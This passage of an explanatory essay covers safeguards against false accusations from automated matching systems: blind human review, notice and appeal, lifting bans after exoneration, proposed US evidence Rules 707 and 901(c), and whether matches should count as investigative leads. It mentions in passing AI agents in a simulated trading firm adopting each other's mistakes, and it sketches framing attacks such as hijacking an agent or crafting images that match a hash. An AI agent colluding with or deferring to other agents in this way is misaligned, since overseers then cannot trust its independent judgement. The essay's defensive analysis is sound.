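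### Review by a person who hasn't seen the score

A human reviewer can be a good second check, but people tend to accept a machine's answer, a habit psychologists call automation bias. In the example, a reviewer who approved every match would be right 83% of the time and would rarely hear about the mistakes.

Even partial deference to the machine makes review less effective. Suppose the reviewer in the example follows the machine half the time and otherwise judges independently, passing 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones. Overall, the reviewer then passes 95% of true matches and 55% of false ones. The probability of guilt is about 90% instead of 98%, and ten or eleven innocent people remain accused instead of two.

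The reviewer should therefore not see the score, the ranking or the suspect's name. For a face search, the operator can show the camera picture beside several candidates in random order, including some the system ranked low, and say that the right person may not be among them. For a file, the reviewer can describe what it shows before learning what it matched. This should expose most pictures crafted to match a listed hash.

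Operators should also mix in cases whose answers they already know. This keeps reviewers alert and measures how many false matches they pass. Without that measurement, the 10% in the example is only an assumption. The test cases should include deliberate fakes as well as accidental lookalikes, since reviewers may be good at spotting one and poor at spotting the other.

If two people review a case, they should write down their answers before they talk. Otherwise one may adopt the other's mistake, as the AI agents in the simulated trading firm did.

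Even a blind reviewer can't tell whether someone planted a genuine file in Anna's account or hijacked her agent. In those cases, only asking the earlier question of who could have produced the evidence can help her.

### Telling the accused and hearing an appeal

The accused often knows something that nobody else does. The researchers whose printers drew piracy complaints knew at once that the complaints were false. Anna may know that her former partner set up her phone, or that she was in hospital that day.

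To use that knowledge, she needs a notice that states what she is accused of doing and when, what kind of signal led to her, what a person has checked since, and how to reply. "Our system matched a file uploaded at 9:14 pm on 3 May from a new device" gives her something to investigate, while a message that she has broken the rules does not. If an early warning would endanger a victim or let a suspect destroy evidence, the operator can delay the notice but should set a date for sending it.

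The appeal should be heard by someone who did not make the original decision, and who has access to the raw evidence and the power to reverse the decision. Anna should not have to explain how somebody framed her, because few people could describe how an attacker forges a watermark from one picture or builds a face that passes a match threshold. She should only have to show that someone else could plausibly have produced the evidence. The operator should then have to find independent support for the accusation or withdraw it.

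Appeals also help the operator estimate how much framing occurs. If the operator records the reason for each reversal, it can replace the invented 18 in the example with a rough minimum. This is only a minimum because some innocent people give up and others never find out what they were accused of.

### Bans that outlast exoneration

A false match can still harm people after they have been cleared. *Squint Hard Enough*, a study of attacks on perceptual hashes by Prokos, Fendley and colleagues, notes that online services often ban users they have reported over suspected abuse images, even when the police decide the match was false. The paper gives no figure for how often this happens.

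One likely reason is that different organisations make the two decisions. The police decide whether there is evidence of a crime, while the service decides whether it wants the person as a customer. A service can reasonably ban people for things that are not crimes. But if it banned someone only because of a match, it has no reason to keep the ban once the match turns out to be false. When the police find that a match was false, the service should review the ban without the user having to ask.

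A ban can also stop people from defending themselves. Anna's account may contain the original photographs, sign-in records and messages that would clear her. The service should freeze these instead of deleting them, and let her or her lawyer get a copy of everything except the disputed file.

The correction also has to reach everyone who received the accusation. The operator may have told the police, another platform or a payment company, and each may have put Anna on its own list. The operator should record every recipient when it sends an accusation, so that it can send each of them the correction and ask for confirmation. It should also correct its own data, because the system may accuse Anna again if a false match added her face to a watchlist or her account to a model's training data.

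### Where the rules of evidence stand

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's methods to be reliable, but the rule does not clearly apply when somebody presents an AI system's output without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button". Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the rules.

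The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same standards to output presented without an expert. It voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to seek comments, with the Department of Justice dissenting, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. A few commenters saw no problem yet that needed a rule. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already receiving such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

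In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule instead of advancing it. Under the new draft, whoever offers AI output would have to notify the other side in advance and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and studies that show a low error rate.

That exception weakens protection for anyone who has been framed, because a low error rate in ordinary tests is little evidence that a system can resist deliberate attacks. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should still consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case. A defence lawyer could use this to ask whether the tests included people trying to make the system name someone innocent. The note should include that question explicitly.

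Rule 707 is not in force, and the committee is not currently seeking comments on it. U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), published on 14 August, lists only Rules 104 and 902 among the evidence rules. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The rule may never take effect, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

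The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) for fabricated evidence. A party who offers a video now needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, and a witness's word usually suffices. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support a finding that it was fabricated. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The first step would prevent a guilty defendant from delaying a trial just by calling every recording a fake.

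The committee concluded in May that such a rule was not yet warranted, though it is keeping a draft ready. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey, only 15 had seen anyone challenge evidence as a deepfake. Five of those 15 wanted a new rule, compared with 55% of the judges who had not seen a challenge. The survey could count only fakes that somebody questioned. The committee learned of the Texas informant's evidence only because a judge mentioned it in response to the survey.

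The first step could be hard for an innocent defendant. Brinsa reports that the committee's adviser, Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. The rest concern its history and the surrounding facts, and the accuser usually has the original file. A judge could make the procedure fairer by ordering the accuser to hand over that file before ruling on whether the defendant has shown enough.

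The two drafts together would not cover every framing attack. Rule 901(c) is about items that AI fabricated, but a hijacked agent's log is authentic, and so is an illegal file that somebody planted in Anna's account. Her photograph of a real event also remains real after someone adds an AI company's watermark to it. Rule 707 is mainly about whether a system works reliably, and a reliable system can still process a false signal. In such cases, the defence has to explain the attack to the court with little help from either rule.

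### Using matches as leads, or barring them

Supporters of using matches as leads point out that investigators often have nothing else to start with. In the invented example, a team could not investigate a million accounts, but it could investigate the 114 that matched and find 95 of the 100 guilty owners. If the match only starts an inquiry, other evidence can clear the innocent before anything serious happens to them. A ban on matches would also hurt victims, such as a child whose abuser investigators would have found only through a match. They also note that police follow up reports from human witnesses, even though witnesses make mistakes too.

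People who would bar matches from some decisions doubt that investigators will treat a match as only a lead. Once investigators have a name, they may look for evidence against that person and stop looking for anyone else. The early steps of an investigation can also do lasting damage. If the police search Anna's home, take her computer and question her employer, a framer may get everything they wanted without a trial.

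Supporters can reply that an anonymous tip has the same dangers, yet the police may follow one up. The comparison is fair, and a sensible standard would be to give an uncorroborated match no more weight than an anonymous tip. This is difficult in practice because people are usually suspicious of anonymous tips, whereas a match from a computer looks impartial even when an attacker chose the result.

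The case for treating a match as a lead is convincing when the first steps are mild and independent evidence is likely to exist. The case for a bar is stronger when the system acts immediately, the harm is hard to reverse, or the only available corroboration comes from the same signal. The table applies this to common decisions. The limits it sets are judgements about fairness, and a country's law may be looser or stricter.

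| Decision | Is a match enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Having a person look at a file or an account | Yes | A record of who looked and why |
| Removing one file | Yes, if the service can restore it | Notice to the user and a way to object |
| Suspending an account | Only briefly, to prevent immediate harm | Review within a fixed time by someone who has not seen the score |
| Closing an account for good | No | Independent evidence, and a chance for the user to answer it |
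| Reporting someone to the police | Only where the law requires a report | A statement of what a person has checked and what nobody has |
| Searching a home or making an arrest | No | Evidence that a framer would have needed different access to fake |
| Convicting someone | No | The same kind of evidence, and an expert whom the defence can question |
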